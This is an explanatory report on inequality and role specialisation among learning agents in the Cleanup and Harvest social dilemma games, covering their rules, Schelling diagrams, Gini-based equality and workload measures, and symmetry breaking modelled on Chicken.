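# Inequality and role specialisation among learning agents in Cleanup and Harvest

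## How Cleanup and Harvest work

Cleanup and Harvest are two simple video games that researchers use to study how groups of artificial agents come to cooperate or fail to. In both, a handful of agents move around a two-dimensional grid and earn one point for every apple they eat. The supply of apples depends on how the group behaves. In Cleanup, apples grow only while agents keep a river clean, while in Harvest they grow back only near apples that the group has left uneaten. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), at the AI laboratory DeepMind, set out the rules of both games in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. Harvest is based on a "commons game" that Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) built at the same laboratory for *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*.

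### Agents that learn by trial and error

Most of the agents in these games are reinforcement learners, programs that improve by trial and error. An episode of play lasts a fixed number of steps, typically 1,000. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a numerical reward, which is usually zero. A neural network implements the agent's policy, the rule that turns its observations into actions. Training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over the episode.

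The algorithms discount future rewards, so training does not quite maximise the return. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, and a common value for γ is 0.99, which Perolat and colleagues used. With that value, an apple 100 steps away is worth 0.37 of an apple now, and an apple 500 steps away is worth less than 0.01. Discounting matters a good deal in games where the damage from greed or idleness arrives late.

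The formal name for such a setting is a partially observable Markov game. It consists of:

- a set of states, each a complete description of the map at one moment;
- a set of actions for each of the N players;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of every possible next state from the present state and everybody's actions together;
- a reward function for each player;
- an observation function, which passes only part of the state to each player.

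The 2018 experiments used five agents. Each agent saw the 15 by 15 cells around it and chose among eight to ten actions for moving, turning and firing beams. Each had its own network and learned from its own reward.

Learning alongside other agents is harder than learning alone. Each agent sees only its surroundings, so an agent among the apples may not see the work that makes them grow. The other agents are also changing their policies, so behaviour that earned high rewards early in training may earn low rewards later, even though the rules of the game are the same. The program gives no reward for cooperation itself. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* that the designer attaches rewards to physical events, such as eating an apple, and leaves the agents to discover strategies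 that the designer may never have thought of.

### Cleanup

In Cleanup, five agents share a map with an orchard and, some distance away, a river. At each step, with probability 0.5, new waste appears at a random place in the river, until waste covers 40% of it, a level called saturation. Waste slows the growth of apples, and at saturation none grow. Every episode starts with the river just past saturation, so the orchard stays bare until an agent cleans the river. Agents remove waste with a beam and earn no reward for doing so.

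The formula for apple growth in the 2018 paper needs careful reading. In the main text Hughes and colleagues (2018) write that waste lowers the growth rate linearly. In the appendix they write that for a "saturation x of the river" apples spawn with probability 0.125x, which on its face makes apples grow fastest in the filthiest water. The main text has the direction right. Hughes and colleagues (2025) give the rule in full for their version of the game:

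P(apple regrows) = p × (h − f) / (h − a)

Here f is the fraction of the river covered by waste, h is the fraction at which growth stops, a is the fraction below which growth runs at its maximum, and p is that maximum. For their learning agents they set p = 0.03, h = 0.32 and a = 0. Each missing apple then has a 3% chance of returning per step when the river is clean, 1.5% when waste covers 16% of it, and 0% when waste covers 32%. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021), whose experiments ran on an open-source rewrite of the games, uses the same linear decrease. The x in the 2018 paper may have stood for the distance from saturation, which would reconcile the two passages, but the paper does not define it that way.

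While the river is below saturation, new waste appears about once every two steps, so agents must clear it at that rate to keep the level steady. The total work is the same whether one agent does it all or five share it, and the rules don't specify how to divide it. An agent at the river cannot eat, and the apples its work produces grow in the orchard, where the agents that stayed behind can eat them. One agent could in principle do all the cleaning, though Hughes and colleagues (2025) note that this would take a long time and good aim, since waste keeps appearing.

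Agents in both games also carry a fining beam. A hit reduces the user's reward by 1 and the target's by 50, and a miss has no effect on either reward. Agents can use the beam to punish free-riders, but fining does not clean the river in Cleanup. The older commons game instead had a "time-out" beam that removed the target from play for 25 steps.

### Harvest

Harvest has patches of apples across the map, but no river and no work to do. An eaten apple may grow back in the same spot. The chance depends on how many other apples are within two cells of that spot, counting steps along the grid.

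| Apples within two cells | Chance of regrowth per step (Hughes and colleagues, 2018) | Average wait at that rate | Chance per step in the 2017 commons game (Perolat and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never | 0 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 20 steps | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps | 0.05 |
| 5 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps | 0.1 |

The top row means that agents can strip a patch of apples for the rest of an episode. Suppose that four apples form a two-by-two block with no other apples near it. If agents eat one, the empty spot regrows with probability 0.05 per step. If they eat two, each empty spot regrows with probability 0.02, so the block produces 0.04 apples per step on average. If they eat three, each empty spot regrows with probability 0.005, and average production drops to 0.015. If they eat all four, no spot has an apple nearby,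 so nothing regrows until the episode ends and the map resets.

Agents that always leave three apples in the block can take about 50 from it in 1,000 steps, while agents that strip it get only four. But an agent that eats the last apple gains a point immediately, and one that spares it may gain nothing, because any of the other four agents can eat it.

Real maps are less regular than this block. An apple just outside a bare area can reseed an empty spot within two cells of it, and regrowth can spread inward from there. The 2018 map has regions joined by a few such apples. To keep a steady supply, a group therefore has to pick from the dense regions and spare the apples that link regions together.

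The difficulty comes from sharing the apples with other agents. When Perolat and colleagues put a single agent on a small map of the commons game, it learned to harvest efficiently and sustainably. A lone agent gets all the later apples that grow because it held back. In a group, an agent that holds back still gives up apples now, but the others collect some of the later ones.

### Providing and holding back

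The two games represent two types of problem that social scientists have long distinguished. Cleanup is a public goods dilemma, in which an individual must make a personal sacrifice to provide something that everyone shares, as in the yearly repair of an irrigation system. Harvest is a commons dilemma, in which a shared resource already exists and each individual is tempted to take too much of it, as with a fishery.

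So cooperation means something different in each game. In Cleanup it is an activity, and an experimenter can count it: so many cells of waste removed by this agent, so many by that one. In Harvest it is an absence, and absences are harder to interpret. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples at all. The group did very well, since it had one mouth fewer to feed. Nobody would call that agent restrained, but the total number of apples eaten does not distinguish incompetence from self-denial. (Jaques and colleagues dropped such runs from their main results.)

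### Versions in use today

DeepMind did not release the code of the 2018 games. Outside researchers and some of the original team wrote an open-source version, *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, on GitHub. Its maintainers have since marked it as deprecated and recommend Melting Pot, DeepMind's public collection of multi-agent games, according to a notice reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *Sequential Social Dilemma Games* page. Melting Pot's Clean Up has seven players. The documentation of a third-party port, meltingpot-pz's *Clean Up*, lists the default settings as a maximum growth chance of 0.05 and no growth once dirt covers 40% of the river.

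Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt both games in *SocialJax*, which runs on graphics processors and trains agents at least 50 times faster than the Melting Pot baselines they tested. Their Harvest has three layouts: an open field, rooms with one entrance that a single agent can defend, and rooms with two entrances that take two agents to defend. The newest variant, *OpenSocialJax* by Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), hides some of the rules and changes them between episodes, so players have to work out which tools clean which waste, or which apples regrow fastest. Raw scores from different papers are hard to compare because group size, growth rates and maps differ, sometimes between two papers that use the same name for the game.

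### What makes a game a social dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar textbook games, a player chooses once between "cooperate" and "defect". Cleanup has no single action for either. Turning left is neither selfish nor generous, and an agent that fires the cleaning beam once may spend the rest of the episode eating. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats cooperativeness as a property of whole policies. Hughes and colleagues (2018) extended the idea to more than two players. Their definition takes a Markov game with two separate sets of policies, one labelled cooperative and one labelled defecting, and compares their payoffs.

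Write C(k) for the average return of a cooperator when k of the other players cooperate, and D(k) for that of a defector in the same company. With five players k runs from 0 to 4. The game is a sequential social dilemma if three conditions hold:

1. C(4) > D(0). Everyone does better when all cooperate than when all defect.
2. C(4) > C(0). A cooperator does better among cooperators than alone among defectors.
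3. At least one of two temptations exists. Fear means D(0) > C(0): when nobody else cooperates, it is better to defect too. Greed means D(4) > C(4): when everybody else cooperates, it is better to exploit them.

(In the original notation the second condition reads R_c(N) > R_c(0), which taken literally refers to a cooperator in a group that has none. Counting only the other players removes the oddity.)

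In familiar two-player games, players may defect out of fear, greed or both. Only fear plays a part in Stag Hunt, where two hunters can catch a stag only together. Only greed does in Chicken, where two drivers race toward each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. The Prisoner's Dilemma involves both. Hughes and colleagues (2018) also call Cleanup and Harvest intertemporal, because defecting is always the best choice over a short enough horizon and the harm comes later.

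### How to read a Schelling diagram

A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots a cooperator's payoff, C(k), and a defector's payoff, D(k), against the number of other players who cooperate, k. At each value of k, a self-interested player makes the choice with the higher line, and the gap between the lines is the gain from choosing it. The slope of a line shows how much a player gains when one more of the others cooperates. If the defectors' line is higher everywhere, self-interest leads every player to defect, however high the payoff would be if everyone cooperated.

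These games are too complicated for anyone to calculate the lines, so researchers estimate them by experiment. Hughes and colleagues (2018) created the two kinds of policy artificially. In Cleanup, they removed the cleaning beam from some agents, forcing them to free-ride, and gave the rest a small share of the group's reward to encourage them to clean. In Harvest, they made some agents cooperate by preventing them from picking apples where few were left. They then trained groups with different mixtures and recorded the returns.

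The clearest published numbers come from human players. Hughes and colleagues (2025) had 120 volunteers play Cleanup in groups of five, with settings adjusted for human reaction times. They counted a player as a cooperator in an episode if the player cleaned on at least 76 steps, and they measured payoff in apples eaten.

| Average apples eaten | No other player cooperates | All four others cooperate |
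|---|---|---|
| By a cooperator | 150.0 | 372.2 |
| By a defector | 109.6 | 465.5 |

The first two conditions hold, since 372.2 is more than both 109.6 and 150.0. Greed is present because the only free-rider in a hard-working group eats about 93 apples more than it would by joining in. Fear is absent because a player who cleaned when nobody else cleaned much still ate more than players in groups where nobody did. These comparisons call for caution because the players sorted themselves into the two classes, and those who cleaned a lot may also have differed from the others in skill. Defectors in this table may have cleaned for up to 75 steps.

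The absence of fear in Cleanup among the 2018 learning agents follows almost entirely from the rules. The river starts saturated, so if nobody cleans, nobody eats, and a lone cleaner does better if it gets even one apple. The agents' diagram also met the first two conditions and showed greed, so Cleanup resembles Chicken more than the Prisoner's Dilemma. The cooperators' line is higher at the left of the diagram and the defectors' line is higher at the right, so the lines must cross. There is a number of cleaners between the two ends at which no cleaner gains by stopping and no free-rider gains by starting. This matters for inequality because, if each agent had to commit to one of the two policies, the stable outcome would be for some to clean and the rest to eat, even though all five agents faced the same rules and had the same abilities.

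But agents do not have to commit to one role. An agent that cleans for 100 steps and then eats for 100 fits neither line of the diagram very well. The diagram also shows only the number of cooperators, not which agents they are or how they divide the task.

### Three ways for a group to succeed

A group can keep its apples growing in at least three ways. Two groups with the same collective return may have divided the work and the food quite differently, and the Gini coefficient, the usual index of inequality, measures only part of that difference.

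When roles are fixed, the same agents always clean and the others always eat. In the 2018 experiments, groups of five agents with a built-in dislike of earning more than others settled into a pattern where two agents did large amounts of cleaning throughout.

In turn-taking, agents clean the river for a while, then return to the orchard as others replace them. Human groups in the 2025 study tended to do this when players could recognise one another, and they earned more when they rotated more.

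When agents divide the map into territories, each keeps to its own stretch of river to clean or patch of apples to harvest. In the commons game, an agent that can drive others out of its patch has reason to leave apples unpicked, because it will eat the ones that grow back.

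## How unequal rewards and unequal work are measured

Researchers usually describe a group in Cleanup or Harvest by its collective return, the sum of all the agents' rewards, and by how evenly the agents shared it. They nearly always calculate evenness from the Gini coefficient, an index economists use for income inequality. Perolat and colleagues introduced an equality score of this kind for the commons game in 2017. Both measures cover only rewards, so researchers have to measure work separately to find out who did the cleaning, and fewer papers do so.

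### The Gini coefficient and the equality score

Write Rᵢ for the return of agent i and N for the number of agents. The Gini coefficient is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

The numerator of G adds up the gaps between the returns of all pairs of agents, counting each pair twice. Dividing by the total return removes the effect of scale, so G stays the same if every agent's return doubles. The equality score is E = 1 − G.

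In a group of five with fixed roles, two agents might clean and eat nothing while three harvest, with returns of (0, 0, 100, 100, 100). Each of the six cleaner-harvester pairs has a gap of 100, and the sum counts each pair twice, so the gaps total 1,200. Dividing by 2 × 5 × 300 = 3,000 gives G = 0.4, so E = 0.6.

G can also be calculated from the Lorenz curve, which shows the share of the total reward held by the poorest x% of agents as x rises from 0 to 100. If all agents have equal returns, the curve is a straight diagonal, since the poorest 40% of agents hold 40% of the reward. In the fixed-roles group, the curve stays at zero for the first two agents, then climbs to a third, two thirds and finally all of the reward. G is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the area under the diagonal. Here that is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4 again.

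Now suppose that the agents take turns at the river and each ends with 60. All the gaps are zero, so G = 0 and E = 1, with the same total of 300. If instead the river stays dirty for almost the whole episode and each agent finds only 5 apples, G is still 0 and E is still 1. The equality score is the same whether all the agents do equally well or equally badly, so it means little without the collective return.

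As long as no return is negative, G is also never lower than the share of members who have nothing, as *Gini index and angle measure as special cases of a wider family* (2015) shows. In the fixed-roles group, two agents out of five have nothing and the other three earn the same, so G equals its minimum of 0.4. If a published G for a five-agent group is 0.15, every agent must have got some apples, because one agent with none would push G to at least 0.2.

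### Where the Gini coefficient misleads

In a group of N agents, G cannot exceed (N − 1)/N, which is 0.5 for two agents and 0.86 for the seven players of Melting Pot's Clean Up. If one of five agents eats all 300 apples, G is 0.8. Many descriptions still give the range as 0 to 1, including that of Jaques and colleagues, whose groups had five agents. Multiplying G by N/(N − 1) stretches the range to 0 to 1. *Foundations of Descriptive and Inferential Statistics* (2013) calls the result the normalised Gini coefficient, and *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) uses it as the basis of its equality score. The choice of formula makes a large difference in small groups. If two agents earn 90 and 10, E is 0.6 by the ordinary formula and 0.2 by the normalised one.

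Different groups can also have the same G. Returns of (30, 30, 30, 30, 180) and (0, 0, 100, 100, 100) both add up to 300 and give G = 0.4, but in the first group one agent earns six times as much as each of the others, while in the second two agents earn nothing and the other three earn the same amount. Readers need the individual returns to tell whether a few agents account for most of the total.

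#### Negative returns

Fines cause a worse problem because they can make returns negative. A hit from the fining beam takes 50 points from its target, so an agent that eats nothing and takes four hits ends the episode with −200. Suppose the returns are (100, 100, 100, −50, −200). The gaps between pairs of agents, each counted twice, add up to 3,000, but the total return is only 50. That gives G = 3,000/(2 × 5 × 50) = 6 and E = −5. If one of the agents with 100 had earned nothing instead, the gaps would still add up to 3,000, but the total return would be −50. G would then be −6 and E would be 7, although the best value of E is supposed to be 1.

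Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023) describe two fixes in *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*. One, which they trace to the Melting Pot paper, counts only positive rewards. If the two fined agents in the example ate nothing, the returns become roughly (100, 100, 100, 0, 0) and G = 0.4. The fines do not affect the index, however large they were.

Xiang and colleagues wanted losses to count, so in their own experiments on Cleanup and Harvest they added the same amount to every value, enough to bring the lowest negative one to just above zero. In the example, adding 200 to every value gives (300, 300, 300, 150, 0) and G = 0.29. This is lower than 0.4, so counting the fines makes the group look more equal than leaving them out.

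The reason is that G falls whenever every agent receives the same extra amount. *On the bias of the Gini estimator* (2025) gives the rule that adding a to every return multiplies G by μ/(μ + a), where μ is the average return before the addition. The lower the poorest agent's return, the more the repair adds to everyone's. If that agent had ended with −1,000 instead of −200, G after the repair would be 0.22, so harsher treatment of one agent would improve the group's score. Reporting apples and fines separately is safer.

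#### Small totals

G is a ratio, so it is unstable when its denominator is small. If five identical agents collect five apples and chance decides who gets each one, G averages 0.43, which is higher than in the fixed-roles group, where two agents work for the benefit of three others. With 300 apples, the average is about 0.06. If nobody eats at all, G is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

Groups that fail at Cleanup can show high inequality without any agent exploiting another. Guo and colleagues give this warning about their own results in *OpenSocialJax*, because the language models with the lowest returns in their tests also had the most unequal returns. The warning also applies to learning curves, since agents often earn very little early in training.

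#### The stretch of time

The value of G depends on the period over which the researcher adds up rewards. Suppose two of five agents clean in each episode and earn nothing, the other three earn 100 each, and the duty rotates. Over five episodes, every agent cleans twice and earns 300 in total. G is 0.4 if the researcher calculates it for each episode and averages the results, but 0 if the researcher first adds up each agent's rewards over the five episodes. Adding up rewards first is better for judging whether any agent is worse off in the long run, while the per-episode average is better for judging whether agents specialise within an episode.

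(Jaques and colleagues print their formula with the rewards of a single time step. Taken literally, it would give 0.8 at every step on which exactly one agent eats an apple.)

Averaging can also hide real inequality. Researchers train several groups from different random starting points, called seeds, and "agent 1" in one group shares only its number with "agent 1" in the next. If roles are fixed within each group but the cleaners have different numbers from group to group, averaging returns by agent number before calculating G will make the combined result look fair.

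Agents can earn equal totals over a long period even if some wait a long time for their turn. Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied this in the Honey-Jar Game, which is much simpler than Cleanup or Harvest. In each episode, between two and ten agents race for one prize. An agent that arrives alone gets 100 points, and agents that tie get a small share each, but if all the agents arrive together, none of them gets anything. The ideal is "perfect alternation", in which each of the N agents wins once in every N consecutive episodes.

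The researchers trained simple reinforcement learners on the game. In groups of three or more, the average agent's reward stayed above 92% of the top earner's, which looks fair. Yet the agents took turns less well than agents moving at random, by 7% to 35% on one of the paper's alternation scores. Random agents, for their part, can pass 90% on the fairness measure with no coordination whatever. (With two agents one of them monopolised the prize, and the ordinary measure did pick that up.)

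The Gini coefficient has the same weakness because it depends on totals and not on order, as Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) note in a companion paper, *The Coordination Gap*. To fix this, they measure both the number of an agent's wins and the gaps between them. Applying this method to Cleanup requires first deciding what counts as a turn, since an agent may visit the river for three steps or three hundred.

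#### Which way is up

Papers also differ in what they call the index. Many plot E but call it the "inverse" of the Gini coefficient, which a reader could take to mean 1/G. Xiang and colleagues plot 1 − G, then write that one type of agent had "the highest Gini coefficient scores" and so the fairest distribution, although its Gini coefficient was the lowest. Guo and colleagues plot G itself, so lower values on their charts mean more equality. Before comparing two papers, it helps to check whether higher values mean more or less equality in each.

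### Measuring who does the work

Rewards are a poor guide to work in Cleanup. Suppose one quick agent clears all the waste and still eats 60 apples, as many as each of the other four. The Gini coefficient (G) of their rewards is 0, although one agent did all the cleaning. Some researchers therefore apply inequality indices to the amount of cleaning each agent does.

The most direct way to measure unequal work is to put each agent's amount of work into the Gini formula in place of its return. *Beyond Task Performance* (Mendoza Barrionuevo, Yanes Luis and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated boats that collect floating plastic, with fast scouts to find the waste and slower foragers to remove it. It calculates this workload Gini within each team, because scouts cannot remove waste and a comparison across teams would only reflect that built-in difference. Agents in Cleanup normally have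 the same abilities, so a workload Gini for the whole group reflects how they came to divide the cleaning.

Wei and colleagues use a "mutual" metric, M, to distinguish joint cleaning from one-sided cleaning in groups of two:

M = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Lᵢ − Lⱼ| / (2(N − 1) Σᵢ Lᵢ)

Lᵢ is the number of steps on which agent i used the cleaning action. M is 1 minus the normalised Gini coefficient of the workloads, so it is 0 when one agent does all the cleaning and 1 when every agent does the same amount.

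Guo and colleagues report the effective number of cleaners to track how language models divide the work over repeated play. The effective number is 1/Σsᵢ², where sᵢ is agent i's share of all the waste cleared. If two agents each clear half the waste, it is 1/(0.25 + 0.25) = 2. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how much a few firms dominate a market.

When some of the agents in a group of five share the cleaning equally and the rest do none, the three indices carry the same information:

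| Agents sharing the cleaning | Workload Gini | M | Effective number of cleaners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The measures disagree when the cleaners do unequal shares of the work. If one agent does 60% of the cleaning and the other four do 10% each, the workload Gini is 0.4 and M is 0.5, the same values as when three of the five agents split the cleaning equally. The effective number is 2.5 rather than 3, because squaring gives extra weight to the largest share. All five agents cleaned, so an effective number of 2.5 does not mean that half the group did no cleaning.

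Papers also count work differently. Wei and colleagues count cleaning actions, which shows how much time an agent gave up to clean. Guo and colleagues count tiles of waste cleared, which shows how much the other agents gained from the cleaning. An agent that keeps firing its beam at clean water scores high on the first measure and zero on the second. In one of Wei and colleagues' settings, the cleaning beam fails half the time, so agents make roughly twice as many attempts as successful shots.

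Indices of reward and work do not show whether the agents that clean are also the ones that get few apples, even when a paper reports both. Suppose that in a group of five, two agents do all the cleaning, half each, and two agents eat nothing while the other three earn 100 each. The workload Gini is 0.6 and the reward Gini is 0.4, whether the two that eat nothing are the cleaners or two others that never learned to find apples. Plotting apples eaten against waste cleaned, with one point per agent, distinguishes these cases. Xiang and colleagues do this and sort agents into four types, according to whether they eat and clean more or less than their population's average.

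### Specialisation or free-riding

Cleaning concentrated in a few agents can reflect either a division of labour or a drop in total cleaning. Suppose five agents clear 60 tiles each, 300 in all, and three of them later stop. If the other two increase to 150 tiles each, the group still clears 300 and has divided the labour. If they stay at 60 each, the group clears only 120, the river gets dirtier and fewer apples grow. In both cases the effective number of cleaners drops from 5 to 2, the workload Gini rises from 0 to 0.6 and M falls from 1 to 0.25, because all three measures depend only on the agents' shares of the cleaning, which are identical.

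Guo and colleagues use total cleaning to distinguish specialisation from free-riding. In their experiments, agents play five trials in a row on the same map with the same hidden rules. The researchers compare total cleaning in the second and fifth trials, leaving out the first because the agents are still learning which tools remove which waste. A steady total with steady or rising returns suggests specialisation, while a falling total with falling returns suggests free-riding.

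The test is sensible, but it measures whether the river still gets cleaned, not whether the arrangement is fair. Three agents that never clean are free-riding on the other two even if the total does not fall. Whether the cleaners are worse off depends on how much they eat, which their rewards measure.

Total cleaning can hide large differences in how clean groups keep the river. New waste arrives at the same rate at any level below saturation, so a group that keeps waste at 10% of the river clears hardly more tiles per episode than one that keeps it at 30%. But under the growth rule in the study of human reputation-seeking by Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), a missing apple is 11 times as likely to return in the cleaner river. Growth stops under that rule once waste covers 32% of the river. Total cleaning is still informative across a wide range of groups. Xiang and colleagues found a correlation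 of 0.88 between the waste that populations cleared and the reward they earned. The number of apples is better evidence for comparing two groups that both keep the river below saturation. Wei and colleagues divide reward by the number of cleaning actions to show how much a group gained for its effort.

### Median, minimum and weighted totals

Several simpler figures make up for some of what the Gini coefficient leaves out. The table sets them beside it for groups already described.

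| Returns | Collective return | G | Median return | Minimum return | Collective return × E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 100, 100, 100 | 300 | 0.4 | 100 | 0 | 180 |
| 30, 30, 30, 30, 180 | 300 | 0.4 | 30 | 30 | 180 |
| 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 300 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 300 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 25 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

The median is the return of the middle agent, so one agent with a very high return cannot inflate it. It can mislead when roles are fixed, though. With two cleaners and three harvesters, the median is 100, higher than under turn-taking, because the middle agent is a harvester. If three agents cleaned and the other two collected 150 each, the collective return would be the same but the median would be 0.

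The minimum return is the quickest check for an agent that gets nothing. Jaques and colleagues in effect applied it to Cleanup agents that they had trained to value the whole group's reward. They searched many settings and found no solution with a collective return above 20 in which every agent earned more than zero. The collective return alone would not have shown this. But the minimum is a crude way to rank groups. It places five agents with 5 apples each above a group that eats 300 apples in total, because two members of the second group eat none.

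Multiplying the collective return by E combines size and equality in one number. If two agents are drawn at random, each from the whole group, the smaller of their two returns is on average the collective return times E, divided by N. In the fixed-roles group, both draws land on a harvester 36% of the time, so the smaller return averages 36 apples and the product is 5 × 36 = 180.

The product also works better than E when agents are fined. Multiplying by the total cancels the division by the total in the Gini formula, so the product doesn't become extreme when the total is near zero. For the returns (100, 100, 100, −50, −200), it is −250, which is plausible for such a group. However, a higher total can offset inequality. A group with fixed roles that earned 500 with E = 0.6 would tie with a turn-taking group that earned 300 with E = 1.

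### The agent that never learned to eat

Jaques and colleagues used this product because in some Harvest runs one agent never learned to collect apples and the group's total rose. They left those runs out of their main results, as Hughes and colleagues (2018) had done, but this excludes some of the most unequal runs. With only five seeds per setting, dropping even one changes the average noticeably.

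They also recalculated all their results as collective return times E. Their agents, which earned an intrinsic reward for influencing others' actions, still scored highest.

Even with this weighting, a run in which one agent fails to learn can score higher than a run in which all agents are competent. Suppose that five competent agents earn 80 each, for a total of 400 and a product of 400. In another run, one agent eats nothing and the other four earn 150 each, so the total is 600, G is 0.2 and the product is 480. One zero among four equal earners lowers the product by only 20%, which a rise of more than 25% in the total outweighs. Reporting the minimum return would reveal the failure, because it is zero in the second run.

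Mendoza Barrionuevo and colleagues measure an agent's effect on the group more directly. They define its marginal contribution as the fall in the group's result when the experimenter removes it, as a fraction of the full group's result. The value is negative if the group does better without the agent. In Harvest, a competent agent can have a negative marginal contribution if it eats too fast, and a run in which one agent fails to learn comes close to showing what happens when such an agent is removed. In Cleanup, removing the only cleaner would eliminate nearly all of the group's return, even if the cleaner's own return was zero.

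The last table lists what each index can separate and what it cannot.

| Index | Distinguishes | Does not distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Collective return | Success from failure | Fixed roles from turn-taking |
| G or E | Equal from unequal returns | Shared success from shared poverty; two poor agents from one rich one |
| Median return | A well-fed majority from a hungry one | A minority that earns nothing from one that earns a little |
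| Minimum return | Groups with and without an agent that gets nothing | One agent with nothing from four |
| Collective return × E | Shared success from shared poverty | A large unequal total from a smaller equal one |
| Workload Gini, M or effective number of cleaners | Shared from concentrated cleaning | Specialisation from free-riding |
| Total cleaning | A division of labour from a drop in effort | One cleaner from five |

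## Why identical learners take different roles

The cleaners and harvesters in a group with fixed roles usually start out alike. They have the same network design, learning algorithm and reward for eating an apple, and the designer assigns no jobs. They become different during training, when learning magnifies small chance differences between them. This is called symmetry breaking. The standard example is a pencil balanced on its point, which could fall in any direction, and a tiny push determines which.

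### From accident to habit

Each agent's network starts with random weights, so the agents at first behave almost randomly, but not identically. In an early episode of Cleanup, one agent may wander near the river and fire its cleaning beam a few more times than the others. This removes some waste, a few apples grow, and the agent later comes across one. Training then makes the actions that came before that apple, including cleaning, slightly more likely. Another agent spends the same episode in the orchard and eats without cleaning anything, so training makes it more likely to stay there.

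Practice then widens the difference between agents. The agent that visits the river more often learns to aim its beam, while the others learn good routes through the trees, and each would at first be bad at the other job. Hughes and colleagues (2018) similarly argue that an agent that begins by cooperating has to learn free-riding by trial and error, and that it will not switch if the extra reward is smaller than what it loses while learning.

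Once one or two agents keep the river fairly clean, an extra cleaner would add few apples and give up the ones it could have eaten. The remaining agents therefore learn to stay away from the river. This gives the existing cleaners more reason to continue, because the orchard would go bare if they stopped.

Copies of a language model can similarly develop different roles even though their weights never change. In the *OpenSocialJax* experiments, Guo and colleagues let each copy carry its own notes from one trial to the next. In one team of five GPT-6 Luna copies, one ate 39 apples in the second trial without entering the river. Another cleared 49 cells of waste, spent 114 steps in or beside the river, and ate nothing.

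### Chicken as a model

The game of Chicken shows why adapting to each other pushes two players toward different roles. The payoffs below are invented, but they have the structure of Chicken, with cleaning in place of swerving.

| Your payoff | The other player cleans | The other player does not clean |
|---|---|---|
| You clean | 3 | 2 |
| You do not clean | 5 | 0 |

If exactly one player cleans, neither gains by switching. The cleaner would drop from 2 to 0 by stopping, and the free-rider would drop from 5 to 3 by starting. If both clean or neither does, either player would gain by switching. So if players don't randomise their choices, the only stable outcomes are the two unequal ones, even though the rules treat the players identically.

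There is also an equal solution, in which each player cleans half the time at random. If the other player cleans with probability q, a player earns 2 + q on average by cleaning and 5q by not cleaning, so the advantage of cleaning is 2 − 4q. This is zero when q is 0.5, so neither player has a reason to change. But each earns only 2.5 on average, because a quarter of the time nobody cleans.

Learning also tends to move players away from this solution. In a simple example, each player changes its probability of cleaning after every round by 0.05 times its current advantage from cleaning. If the players start at 0.51 and 0.49, the first player's advantage is 0.04 and the second's is −0.04, so they move to 0.512 and 0.488. The gap grows by 20% per round, and after 22 rounds one player always cleans and the other never does. If both start at 0.6, both drift down towards 0.5 and stay together until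 a chance difference separates them. Such differences are common among real learners, because they choose actions at random and learn from different experiences.

### How far Cleanup resembles Chicken

In Chicken, a player does best by free-riding on a cooperator, followed by mutual cooperation, cooperating alone, and mutual defection. The average scores of the human players studied by Hughes and colleagues (2025) fall in the same order. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues told some copies of GPT-6 Luna to care about the whole group and others to care only about their own score. They also found an incentive to free-ride on cooperators (greed) but none to defect when everyone else defects (fear). A lone cooperator earned more than a defector in a group of defectors, even though the defectors were free to clean.

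If the lines of a five-player Schelling diagram cross so that two cleaners is the stable number, any of ten pairs could be the cleaners, and the diagram does not predict which pair. The stable number depends on the rules of the game. *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (2024) includes a many-player game about clearing snowdrifts that is stable with a single worker, because a player should cooperate if nobody else does and free-ride otherwise.

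The comparison fails when one cleaner cannot achieve anything alone. In the seven-player Clean Up of *SocialJax*, Guo and colleagues report that apples grow only if at least three agents cooperate. The first agent to start cleaning gains nothing, so a group in which nobody cleans is stable too, as in Stag Hunt. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) uses the term "minimum viable coalition size" for the smallest number of cooperators that makes each of them better off than if everybody defected. It is 1 in Chicken and at least 3 in this version of Clean Up. (Guo and colleagues themselves file Clean Up under the tragedy of the commons and not under Chicken.)

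A bigger problem is that selfish learners often fail to reach the stable outcome that Chicken predicts, in which somebody cleans. The ordinary selfish agents of Hughes and colleagues (2018) did badly in Cleanup, and those in *SocialJax* earned an average return of zero. A Schelling diagram compares policies that already work. The cooperators in the 2018 diagram learned with a group reward, while a selfish learner has to discover that cleaning now leads to apples later. Chicken therefore describes reasonably well how a group divides the work once some agents have learned to clean, but it doesn't reliably predict whether any agents will learn to do so.

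### Specialisation without a dilemma

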